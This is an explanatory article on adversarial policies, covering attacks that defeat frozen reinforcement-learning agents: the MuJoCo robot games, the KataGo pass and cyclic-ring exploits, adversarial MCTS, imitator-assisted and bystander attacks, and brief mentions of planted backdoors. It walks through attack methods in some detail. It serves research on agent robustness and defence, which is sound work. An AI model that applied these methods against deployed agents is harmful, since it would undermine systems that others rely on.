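# Adversarial policies against reinforcement learning agents and superhuman game AIs

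## What is an adversarial policy, and how does it differ from other attacks on trained agents?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a Go program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, when KataGo searches deeply enough to outplay any human. The trained program loses to amateurs, and it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade, over a month of public games on a Go server.

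The program that beat KataGo is an adversarial policy. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. An adversarial policy defeats one particular trained agent, the victim, by causing it to make mistakes, and need not be good against other opponents. It uses only legal actions, which in Go means placing stones and passing. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack in games between simulated robots, and Wang and colleagues applied it to Go. Both papers examine how an agent can perform superbly on average and still do terribly in the worst case.

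### How an agent learns to act

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual setup as a loop. The agent receives an observation of the environment's state, which may be complete (a Go board) or partial (a camera's view of a street), and its policy picks an action. The action changes the state, the agent receives a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The agent isn't told which action would have been correct, so it may need a great many games to learn from the rewards which of two hundred moves mattered.

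When the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its rules consist of a transition function T, which gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function R, which gives the score.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures performance at this moment, from the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. A state can therefore bring little immediate reward and still have a high value. Go is an extreme case because, if a win scores 1 and a loss 0, no move before the last brings any reward, and the value of a position is the probability of winning from it.

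### Two players, self-play and search

With a second agent, the next state depends on both agents' actions. The standard model is the two-player Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that takes both players' actions as input, and a reward function for each player. The game is zero-sum if one player's gains always equal the other's losses.

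Self-play is the usual way to train for such games. The agent plays against current or past copies of itself, which the learning algorithm treats as part of the environment. In Murphy's chess example, swapping the two sides' pieces in the input lets one network play both colours. The opponent improves as the learner does, without human games or teachers. DeepMind's AlphaZero made the method famous. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. KataGo uses the same method, with changes that greatly reduce the computation needed for training.

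Programs of this family have two components, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes: a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates how the game will end. (Some writers speak of a policy network and a value network. In AlphaZero and KataGo they share one body.)

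The search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, MCTS for short. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. Where it is the program's own turn to move, the walk goes to the move c with the highest score on this formula, which Wang and colleagues give for KataGo:

Q(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

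Q(c) is the average value estimate over the positions already searched from c onwards, and P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current node down, n(c) is the number from c down, and α is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far, and the right-hand term favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been searched little. On the opponent's turns the signs flip, so the walk follows moves that look bad for the program. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds that position and the network evaluates it. When the search ends, the program picks its move according to how much each candidate was searched.

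Search and the network improve each other in training. The policy head is trained towards the search's choices, which are usually better than its own initial ones, and the value head towards the actual results of the games. But the search's value estimates (Q) and move probabilities (P) both come from the network, so search can correct a network error only by going deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game.

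Search effort is measured in visits, the number of search steps spent on one move. At one visit, KataGo does no searching and plays straight from its policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional at one visit, ranks among the world's top 500 players at 8, and becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128. At 512 visits, they place it more than 600 rating points above the best human. They got these figures by chaining together results between different programs, assuming that ratings are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). That assumption is fair for ordinary opponents but fails for an adversarial policy.

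### What changes when the victim stops learning

The whole subject rests on one simplification. Suppose that the victim has finished its training and its owner has frozen it, so that its policy π no longer changes. Write a for the adversary's action and b for the victim's. In state s the adversary chooses a. The victim's policy, given the same state, produces b with probability π(b | s). The game then applies both actions and moves to a new state s′. From where the adversary stands, the last two steps are one: an action goes in, and a new state and a reward come out. So the attacker can fold the victim into the rules of the game:

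T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all the victim's actions b

The reward function absorbs the victim in the same way. What remains has one set of states, one player's actions, one transition function and one reward function, which makes it an ordinary MDP. Gleave and colleagues state the result in this form, and it means that an attacker needs no special theory of attack. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do, with a reward for beating the victim. To the algorithm the victim is a feature of the landscape, like gravity or the edge of the board. (If the victim has a memory, that memory has to count as part of the state, and the adversary then sees only part of the state.)

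Murphy writes almost the same equation for self-play, except that the π inside the sum is the learner's own policy, which changes with every round of training. In an adversarial attack, π is the victim's policy and is fixed, so the adversary can spend its whole training learning how one opponent plays. Wang and colleagues call this setup victim-play, in which the two agents play each other but only the adversary learns.

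The attacker has to learn even though the rules of Go are public, because T′ contains the victim's policy π as well as T, and the attacker has no formula for π. It can only play against the victim, or run it, and observe what it does. How much of this it can do is part of the threat model, which defines what an attacker can see and control and what resources it can use. Gleave and colleagues allow only black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues allow gray-box access, in which the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least gray-box access to it. White-box access also includes the weights.

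Freezing a deployed policy is common practice. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, give the further example of drones and legged robots, whose makers cannot let them experiment in the field. Even with regular updates, the policy may stay the same for months, and an attack that works on one unit works on every unit sold. Ma and colleagues also extend the reduction to teams. If every member of the victim's team follows a fixed policy, the contest becomes a problem for the adversary's team alone, though one with several learners, each of which may see only part of the environment.

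### Best responses and exploitability

Game theorists call the solution to this one-player problem, the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent, a best response to that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected score, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least that score against any opponent.

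Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. For a player using policy π, let v be the value of the game to that player, and u(π, σ) the player's expected score against an opponent who uses policy σ. Then:

exploitability of π = v − min u(π, σ), the minimum being over all opposing policies σ

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors, for an average score of 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25. The player breaks even against constant rock and gains 0.25 against constant scissors. No mixture of the three does better against this player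 than constant paper, so constant paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

The definition here scores a single policy, as in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023). Other papers score a pair of policies together, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. If both players favour rock in this way, *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) would add the two shortfalls and get 0.5, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) would average them and get 0.25.

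Wang and colleagues distinguish an adversarial policy from an opponent that is simply stronger by looking for non-transitivity, a ring in which each player beats the next. In one rock-paper-scissors example, constant paper beats a player who favors rock, that player beats constant scissors, and constant scissors beats constant paper. Constant paper loses every round to constant scissors, which makes it four times as exploitable as the player it beats. In Go, the ring they look for is that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. A version of KataGo trained for another year would presumably beat the old version too, but the researchers would hesitate to call that an attack. For the same reason, they track the adversary's computing time.

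A winning response to KataGo was expected to exist, because no program can play Go perfectly and so every program must have weaknesses. It was less certain that an attacker could find one with a practical amount of compute, since self-play should already have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find. Computing the exact best response is also infeasible in a game with roughly 10^170 positions, so a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is.

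Even an exact measure of exploitability doesn't show how hard the exploit is to learn. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is plainly better. Later work on measuring worst cases in large games takes up this issue.

Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity like driving. A driver intent on a collision can damage even the most carefully driven autonomous car, and we would learn little about the car's software from the crash. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, a policy that does worse on average than the value of the game has a flaw.

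### Where else an attacker can act

Most research on attacking trained agents gives the attacker more power than an opposing player would have. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a software library and benchmark for such attacks, traces the field to Huang and colleagues, who in 2017 degraded the performance of several kinds of trained agent by making small, calculated changes to their observations. Such an attacker must be able to alter the victim's input directly, which Gleave and colleagues doubt is usually possible outside the laboratory. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can send orders that will appear in a rival program's data feed, but cannot change a third party's orders.

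In some systems, attackers can easily tamper with the input. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) studies a system that takes medical answers as input, so an attacker can enter false answers without hacking any cameras. Other attacks alter the victim's actions or physical conditions such as friction, and *TrojanTO* (2025) lists altered rewards and planted backdoors as further threats. A backdoor is behaviour that an agent learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Planting one takes a powerful attacker. *PolicyGuard* (2026) assumes one who can design any trigger and manipulate any training episode. A company that trains agents for customers has that power.

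| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker must control | Realistic example |
|---|---|---|
| As an opponent | One player in the shared environment, through legal actions only | A trader places orders that lead a rival's trading program into bad deals |
| On observations | The data that reach the victim, usually within a limit on the size of the change | Someone enters false answers in an automated medical questionnaire |
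| On actions or dynamics | The victim's commands, or forces and conditions around it | Someone shoves a walking robot or makes its floor slippery |
| On training data | Rewards, episodes or recorded data, before deployment | A supplier plants a trigger in an agent and then sells it |
| As a teammate | One member of a cooperating group | One drone in a search team runs altered software |

The boundaries between these attacks are not always clear. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls neither an opponent nor a teammate, only bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task, like another car in traffic. Researchers also classify adversarial policies in different ways, all of which fit. The questionnaire paper files them under manipulation of the environment, Ma and colleagues call them a form of action manipulation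 because the attacker controls the adversary's actions, and Gleave and colleagues think of them as a way of producing harmful observations by natural means.

It matters more whether the powers a threat model gives the attacker make sense together. Lan and colleagues made KataGo play poorly, when it was using little search, by adding two well-chosen moves to the board. The game record then implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a bad move. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could force moves on KataGo could simply make it resign.

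## How do adversarial policies beat agents in simulated physical games?

Gleave and colleagues looked for adversarial policies in four games between simulated robots. Bansal and colleagues had built the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and released them in 2018 with trained players, which Gleave and colleagues used as victims.

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
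- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a humanoid kicker and a humanoid goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

No cameras are involved. Each player receives the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

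The victims had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. A timestep is one tick of the simulator, in which each player chooses an action. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it was not rewarded specifically for running, blocking or kicking. Black-box access let it play the victim an unlimited number of times.

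### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary plays the blocker and wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent from Bansal's collection. It drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up. The runner falls over without any contact between them, although little is in its way. In Kick and Defend, the adversary doesn't stand up either, but it still does better than the normal opponents against most of the victims.

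In Sumo Humans, falling over loses the match, so the adversary learns to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims falls over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary does less well against the other two, winning 62% and 45% of its games, which is worse than the normal opponents do. It also does poorly in Sumo Ants.

In Bansal's version of sumo, the game was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this rule so that the fallen player loses, which lets an adversary win without contact.

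### Why the victims fall over

Perhaps the adversary just gets in the way. To check, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim to its opponent: they replaced the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values from a typical starting pose. Against the normal blocker in You Shall Not Pass, blindness hurts, as one would expect, and the blocker's win rate rises from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, the blinded runner wins 99% of games. The adversary's body is the same obstacle in both cases, so the damage must come through what the runner observes. (The three policies also form a non-transitive set, since the blinded runner is worse at the ordinary game and yet beats the adversary that beats the sighted one.)

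Extra information can make a trained network play worse, even though it could never harm an ideal reasoner, which could always ignore it. The runner's network responds to the positions of the opponent's limbs whether or not they matter to the race.

The victim may never have faced an opponent lying on the floor, but unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to make it lose in You Shall Not Pass or the sumo games. The researchers tested two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moves at random and one that exerts no force, and both win less than 1% of those games. In Kick and Defend they win 30% to 50%, which suggests that some of the victims in that game are fragile.

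The researchers then recorded the activations of the victim's policy network (the outputs of its internal units) during games against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which patterns are usual. Of all the opponents, the adversary produced the least likely patterns in the victim. But the random opponent's were only slightly more likely, and it hardly ever wins outside Kick and Defend, so abnormal activations don't seem to fully explain the attack. The adversary has found particular strange inputs, among many harmless ones, that lead the victim to act badly.

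The attack may also work better when the adversary controls more of the victim's input. In Sumo Humans, 24 of the numbers the victim observes are the opponent's joint positions. In Sumo Ants, only 15 are, and the attack is much weaker. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because several researchers had found image classifiers easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. But the evidence is weak because it comes from only two games, and the robots differ in more than their number of joints. For example, the ant stands on four legs instead of two.

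### Retraining the victim

The natural defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass by fine-tuning the victim, a runner, which means continuing to train its finished network. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. However, a runner fine-tuned only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner that faced one of the two, chosen at random for each game, kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

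Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. This is some progress, since tripping is a fair way for a blocker to win, and the retrained runners no longer collapsed just from seeing an opponent on the floor. The researchers hoped that a larger version of the defence, with a growing and varied pool of opponents, would do better.

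### Stronger attacks on the same robots

A reward that comes only at the end of the game gives the adversary little information about the victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) adds a second network, the imitator, which learns to copy the victim from records of its play. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's play from the victim's, and the imitator improves by producing play that the discriminator misclassifies. At every step, the adversary receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as part of its input. The adversary and imitator train together because the victim's behaviour depends on the adversary's actions.

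In Kick and Defend, this adversary won 89% of games, compared with 48% for the original attack when Bui and colleagues re-ran it. In Sumo Ants, it won only 3% of games, compared with 39% for a normal opponent, but it won or drew 80%. The ants can easily get a draw by throwing themselves to the ground before contact, and the adversary had learned to play for a draw this way.

Bui and colleagues also blinded the adversary to the victim, leaving it only the imitator's prediction. In Sumo Humans it still won 66% of games, while the original attack fell to 0% when blinded. In You Shall Not Pass, blinding only reduced the original attack's win rate from 56% to 48%, presumably because an adversary that wins by lying in a particular pose has little need to see the victim.

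In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the adversary's reward. Given a description of the game, the model proposes four reward functions as code. An adversary trains briefly under each, and a second copy of the model reads the training records and picks the best reward function, which becomes the starting point for the next round. Four rounds were enough to produce the final reward, which for Sumo Humans includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent.

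Jiang and colleagues further concentrate the attack on critical states, the moments when a bad action harms the victim most. They find these moments by training a selector that replaces the victim's action with a random one at a limited number of moments and learns which replacements do the most harm. In Kick and Defend, replacing actions at the selected moments raised the victim's failure rate from 48% to 83%, while replacing the same number at random moments raised it only to 51%. The adversary then receives extra reward at the selected moments for small changes in the victim's observations that produce large changes in its actions.

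The table gives the share of games that each adversary won.

| Game | Original attack, re-run by Bui and colleagues | With an imitator | Original attack, re-run by Jiang and colleagues | With model-written rewards and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 67% | 51% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 89% | 68% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 72% | 37% | 65% |

Only figures from the same paper are comparable. The two re-runs of the original attack differ by as much as 20 percentage points, and in You Shall Not Pass both are far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported. The original figure may be higher partly because it comes from the best of five training runs. In Sumo Humans, how draws are counted probably matters as well, since the original attack won 22% of games but won or drew 61% in the re-run by Bui and colleagues.

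The higher win rates may also reflect general wrestling skill. A reward for staying upright and pushing the other wrestler off balance would train a decent sumo wrestler, so a high win rate under that reward doesn't show that the adversary has found a flaw peculiar to this victim. Testing the adversary against other opponents would show whether it has. Jiang and colleagues also let the attacker see the victim's observations, which the original attack did not require.

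### Attackers with a poor view, and bystanders

In the robot games, the adversary always knows where its opponent is. Ma and colleagues removed this advantage in simple two-dimensional chase games, where a team of trained predators (the victims) hunts faster prey that the attacker controls. The prey may fail to see each predator with some probability, see only within a certain distance, or lose sight of anything in a forest.

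The SUB-PLAY attack divides the problem by how many predators a prey can see. With three predators there are four cases, from none to three, and each gets its own policy. Some cases come up rarely, so their policies would have too little experience to learn from. SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between cases, favouring copies between neighbouring cases and into cases with little experience. During the chase, each prey counts the predators in view and switches to the matching policy.

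The predators' performance, a combined measure of catches and collisions, fell on average to between 52% and 59% of its baseline, depending on how the view was restricted. The baseline is easy to beat because it comes from scripted prey that move at a fixed speed and change direction only when they hit something. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators at all. The prey mostly run to the edge of the map at full speed and stay there. They had learned something specific to the trained predators, as Ma and colleagues showed by also testing them against scripted predators. In one setting, the trained predators caught the SUB-PLAY prey in 58% of games and the scripted prey in 90%, while the scripted predators caught the SUB-PLAY prey slightly more often than the scripted prey, in 31% of games compared with 26%.

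Retraining the predators for five rounds did not stop the attack. Rotating among several policies did not stop it either, as long as the attacker could practise against all of them. When the attacker had access to only a third of the policies, the attack was usually less effective, by up to 43%, though in a few settings it was more effective.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains bystanders to attack a victim whose reward they don't know. Because the bystanders can't use the negative of that reward as their own, the researchers list ways for the victim to fail, such as taking damage or running out of time, and reward them for causing these failures. The bystanders see only part of the scene, so another network learns to estimate from their observations how much each step contributed to the final result.

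In the war game StarCraft II, neutral soldiers cut a trained team's win rate from 95% to 8% in an eight-against-eight battle. In a driving simulator, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The driving results are harder to interpret because the attacker had three cars in each scene, against only one victim at the intersection. Even a faultless car might fail against them, as it might against the collision-seeking driver.

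As in You Shall Not Pass, retraining made the victims worse when they weren't under attack, and here the drop was larger. On one StarCraft map, retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence with a mathematical guarantee for two-player contests, kept the victim's win rate at 82% in a one-against-one battle, but this fell to 38% when the researchers changed the number of bystanders and retrained them.

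### How far these victims are from deployed systems

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, wrote that trained policies "may soon be widely deployed" and named driving, negotiation and automated trading as areas of active research. But the victims in these experiments are research agents in simulators, and the robots' networks are small. The part that Gleave and colleagues examined has two layers of 64 units.

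The robots also receive their opponent's exact joint positions, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its sensors. The driving simulator in the bystander experiments leaves out perception so that researchers can study decisions alone. These experiments can't show whether sensor errors would blur a carefully chosen pose until it no longer works or give an attacker more to exploit.

The other obstacle is training the adversary. If that takes 20 million timesteps against a frozen victim, the attacker needs a copy of the victim, or something very similar, and a simulator accurate enough that what works in it also works in the real world. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle when the victim is a program that anyone can download and its real environment is a board on a computer.

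## How does a program that loses to amateurs beat the strongest Go AI?

Because KataGo is free to download, the strongest adversary that Wang and colleagues trained could learn from about a million games against it.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is far stronger than any human, and every game it trained on was against an opponent trying to win, so its average performance ought to predict its worst. Other researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would leave few rock-paper-scissors loops among the best players. Go players had also used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the two weaknesses they later found.

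### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into either one would have no liberties. Stones that can't escape capture are dead, but they stay on the board until someone captures them. Good players usually don't capture them, because it gains nothing.

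A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. In these games, White gets an extra 6.5 points for moving second.

Before counting the score, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs need rules that work without this agreement, and the standard choice is the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo's version makes one exception, removing enemy stones from territory surrounded by "pass-alive" groups, which would survive even if their owner passed forever and the opponent kept playing.

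### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method by replacing self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against KataGo. The adversary learned only from positions where it was to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The search needed a larger change. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies, and assumes the opponent will avoid moves that turn out badly. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same program, but an adversary needs to find the moves that KataGo in particular answers badly.

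Wang and colleagues therefore developed Adversarial MCTS, which uses the victim's network for the victim's turns. In the sampling variant, when the search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it draws a move at random from the probabilities given by the victim's policy head. On the adversary's turns, it uses KataGo's formula, PUCT, with values and move probabilities from the adversary's own network. Timbers and colleagues independently built a similar search to attack a copy of AlphaZero.

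The averages and counts in the formula now leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. This is presumably because the adversary's network, which trained only on its own turns, can't reliably evaluate the others. After the search, the adversary picks each move with probability proportional to n(c)^(1/τ), where n(c) is the move's count and the constant τ controls how random the choice is.

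Suppose KataGo's policy head gives passing a probability of 90% in a position where passing loses the game. An ordinary search would find the loss after a few steps and stop predicting the pass. The sampling variant would keep predicting a pass 90% of the time regardless of the result, so the adversary would learn to aim for this position.

The sampling variant exactly models a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. The recursive variant fixes this by running the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which takes much more computation. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 might need around 2.5 million extra evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling variant and used it for most of their tests.

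The adversary's network began with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required white-box access, and the researchers also wanted the adversary to explore odd moves rather than become a slightly stronger KataGo. The network was small, using about a fiftieth as much computation per position as the KataGo network it would eventually face.

A random network loses every game to KataGo, so the results can't show which of its moves were better. KataGo's training method helps because it also teaches networks to predict things besides who wins, such as who will own each point at the end, which they can learn equally well from lost games.

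Training against increasingly strong opponents also helped. KataGo's developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout its training. The adversary started against a weak checkpoint and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half of its games. The strongest adversary trained first against eleven checkpoints that played without search. It then trained against the last of these, the strongest network available, with search that doubled roughly each time the adversary's win rate reached 75%, up to 131,072 visits.

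### Winning by a pass

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. It learned to secure one corner of the board, let KataGo take everything else, and scatter a few stones through KataGo's area. A human would call those stones dead. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before it has finished securing its territory. The adversary then passes too, ending the game. It wins because its corner counts, while the empty points in KataGo's much larger area border stones of both colours and so count for neither player.

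The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In another sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own value head evaluated these positions almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate them.

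Even very crude attacks worked on some networks. A checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. The strongest checkpoint was harder to beat, but it still lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played random moves around the edge, mostly because of White's extra points.

Many Go players were unimpressed. In the discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* on the forum LessWrong, several pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under any rules that humans use, and argued that the researchers had only exploited a technicality of computer scoring. One commenter thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the way its human users would want.

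Tony Wang, who devised the sampling search, replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its network takes the rules in force as part of its input. The researchers had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. Some critics then pointed to KataGo's exception for dead stones, which seemed to make capturing them unnecessary. But the exception applies only inside pass-alive territory, and KataGo's groups in the published games weren't pass-alive. One critic who had blamed the scoring system looked up the definition and withdrew the claim.

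Search hindered the attack more than the rules did. When KataGo used just 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The recursive variant raised it to 88%, but won only 8% of games at 16 visits, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked. Participants in the discussion reported that David Wu, KataGo's creator, could not get the program to make the losing pass with even a little search. They also argued that the policy head is meant to suggest moves for the search to check, so its mistakes alone are no cause for concern. The pass attack exposes a real fault in the network, but people who use KataGo normally would never encounter it.

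### Blocking the pass and attacking again

Wang and colleagues responded to the objection that the first adversary won on a technicality by patching KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patched version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used search.

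The patch created a new weakness. In a standoff that Go players call seki, whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move first. One adversary learned to set up this situation but lost to the unpatched KataGo, so the researchers tested their main adversary on both versions.

That adversary started again from random weights and went through several styles of play. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties and capturing the whole group at once. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on the cyclic attack, which captures a ring-shaped group. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps that took more moves to complete.

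As the adversary got better at beating strong checkpoints, it got worse at beating the weakest one. A Go expert on the team, who studied the games, suspects that the weak checkpoint was no better at detecting the traps. When the weak checkpoint was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

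Wang and colleagues describe one typical game in detail. KataGo plays black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays white.

White plays badly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 90%. At move 20, White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to Black. Black surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones eventually join into a ring.

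At move 74, White begins using its "dead" stones to help surround the ring, which takes more than a hundred moves. KataGo often doesn't respond directly to moves like these, perhaps because it is so strong in that part of the board that it seems able to ignore them. White stones end up both inside and around the ring. Black can still save the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting it to another black group.

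Until move 189, Black has simple ways to do this and win by a huge margin. The expert who analysed the game thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere, White makes move 189, and the ring can't escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black can't make up the loss.

KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In one randomly chosen game, the prediction swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly. Rings are rare in ordinary play, and Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as it goes round the ring, which would make the group look very safe.

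The attack usually ends in a large win for one side or the other. In the sample games on the cyclic-attack page of *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary mostly wins by more than 100 points, but one of its losses is by 282.5. It gives away most of the board to set the trap, so if the ring escapes, the adversary has almost nothing left. The ring also needs space, and the adversary won no games on boards smaller than 12 by 12.

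These are the results against the unpatched KataGo on a full-sized board, with the adversary using 600 visits throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Against the patched version at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7%, so neither passing nor the patch explains its success.

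This attack took much more compute than the first. Training the adversary took the equivalent of one V100 GPU running for six years, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did, but the later games took a lot of compute because the victim was searching so heavily. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

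All of this concerns the strongest rated KataGo network of 2022. KataGo's developers began training later networks on ring positions in December 2022. But in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a new cyclic adversary still won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

### How much protection search gives

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but the drop doesn't measure how much KataGo's judgement improves. The two highest search settings had only 50 games each, so either win rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points. KataGo also ran the 10-million-visit search in 1,024 parallel threads to finish in reasonable time, and splitting the same number of visits among more threads tends to weaken its play. The adversary's model of KataGo leaves out search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more, and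 some of KataGo's extra wins may come from the adversary's resulting mistakes.

The adversary does make those mistakes. In four of ten games it lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. In some cases, its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend.

To test KataGo's judgement, the researchers took ten games it had lost while using 1,600 visits and had it search longer from the last position in each game where it could still have won. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. More search does help, at levels that are practical in serious play.

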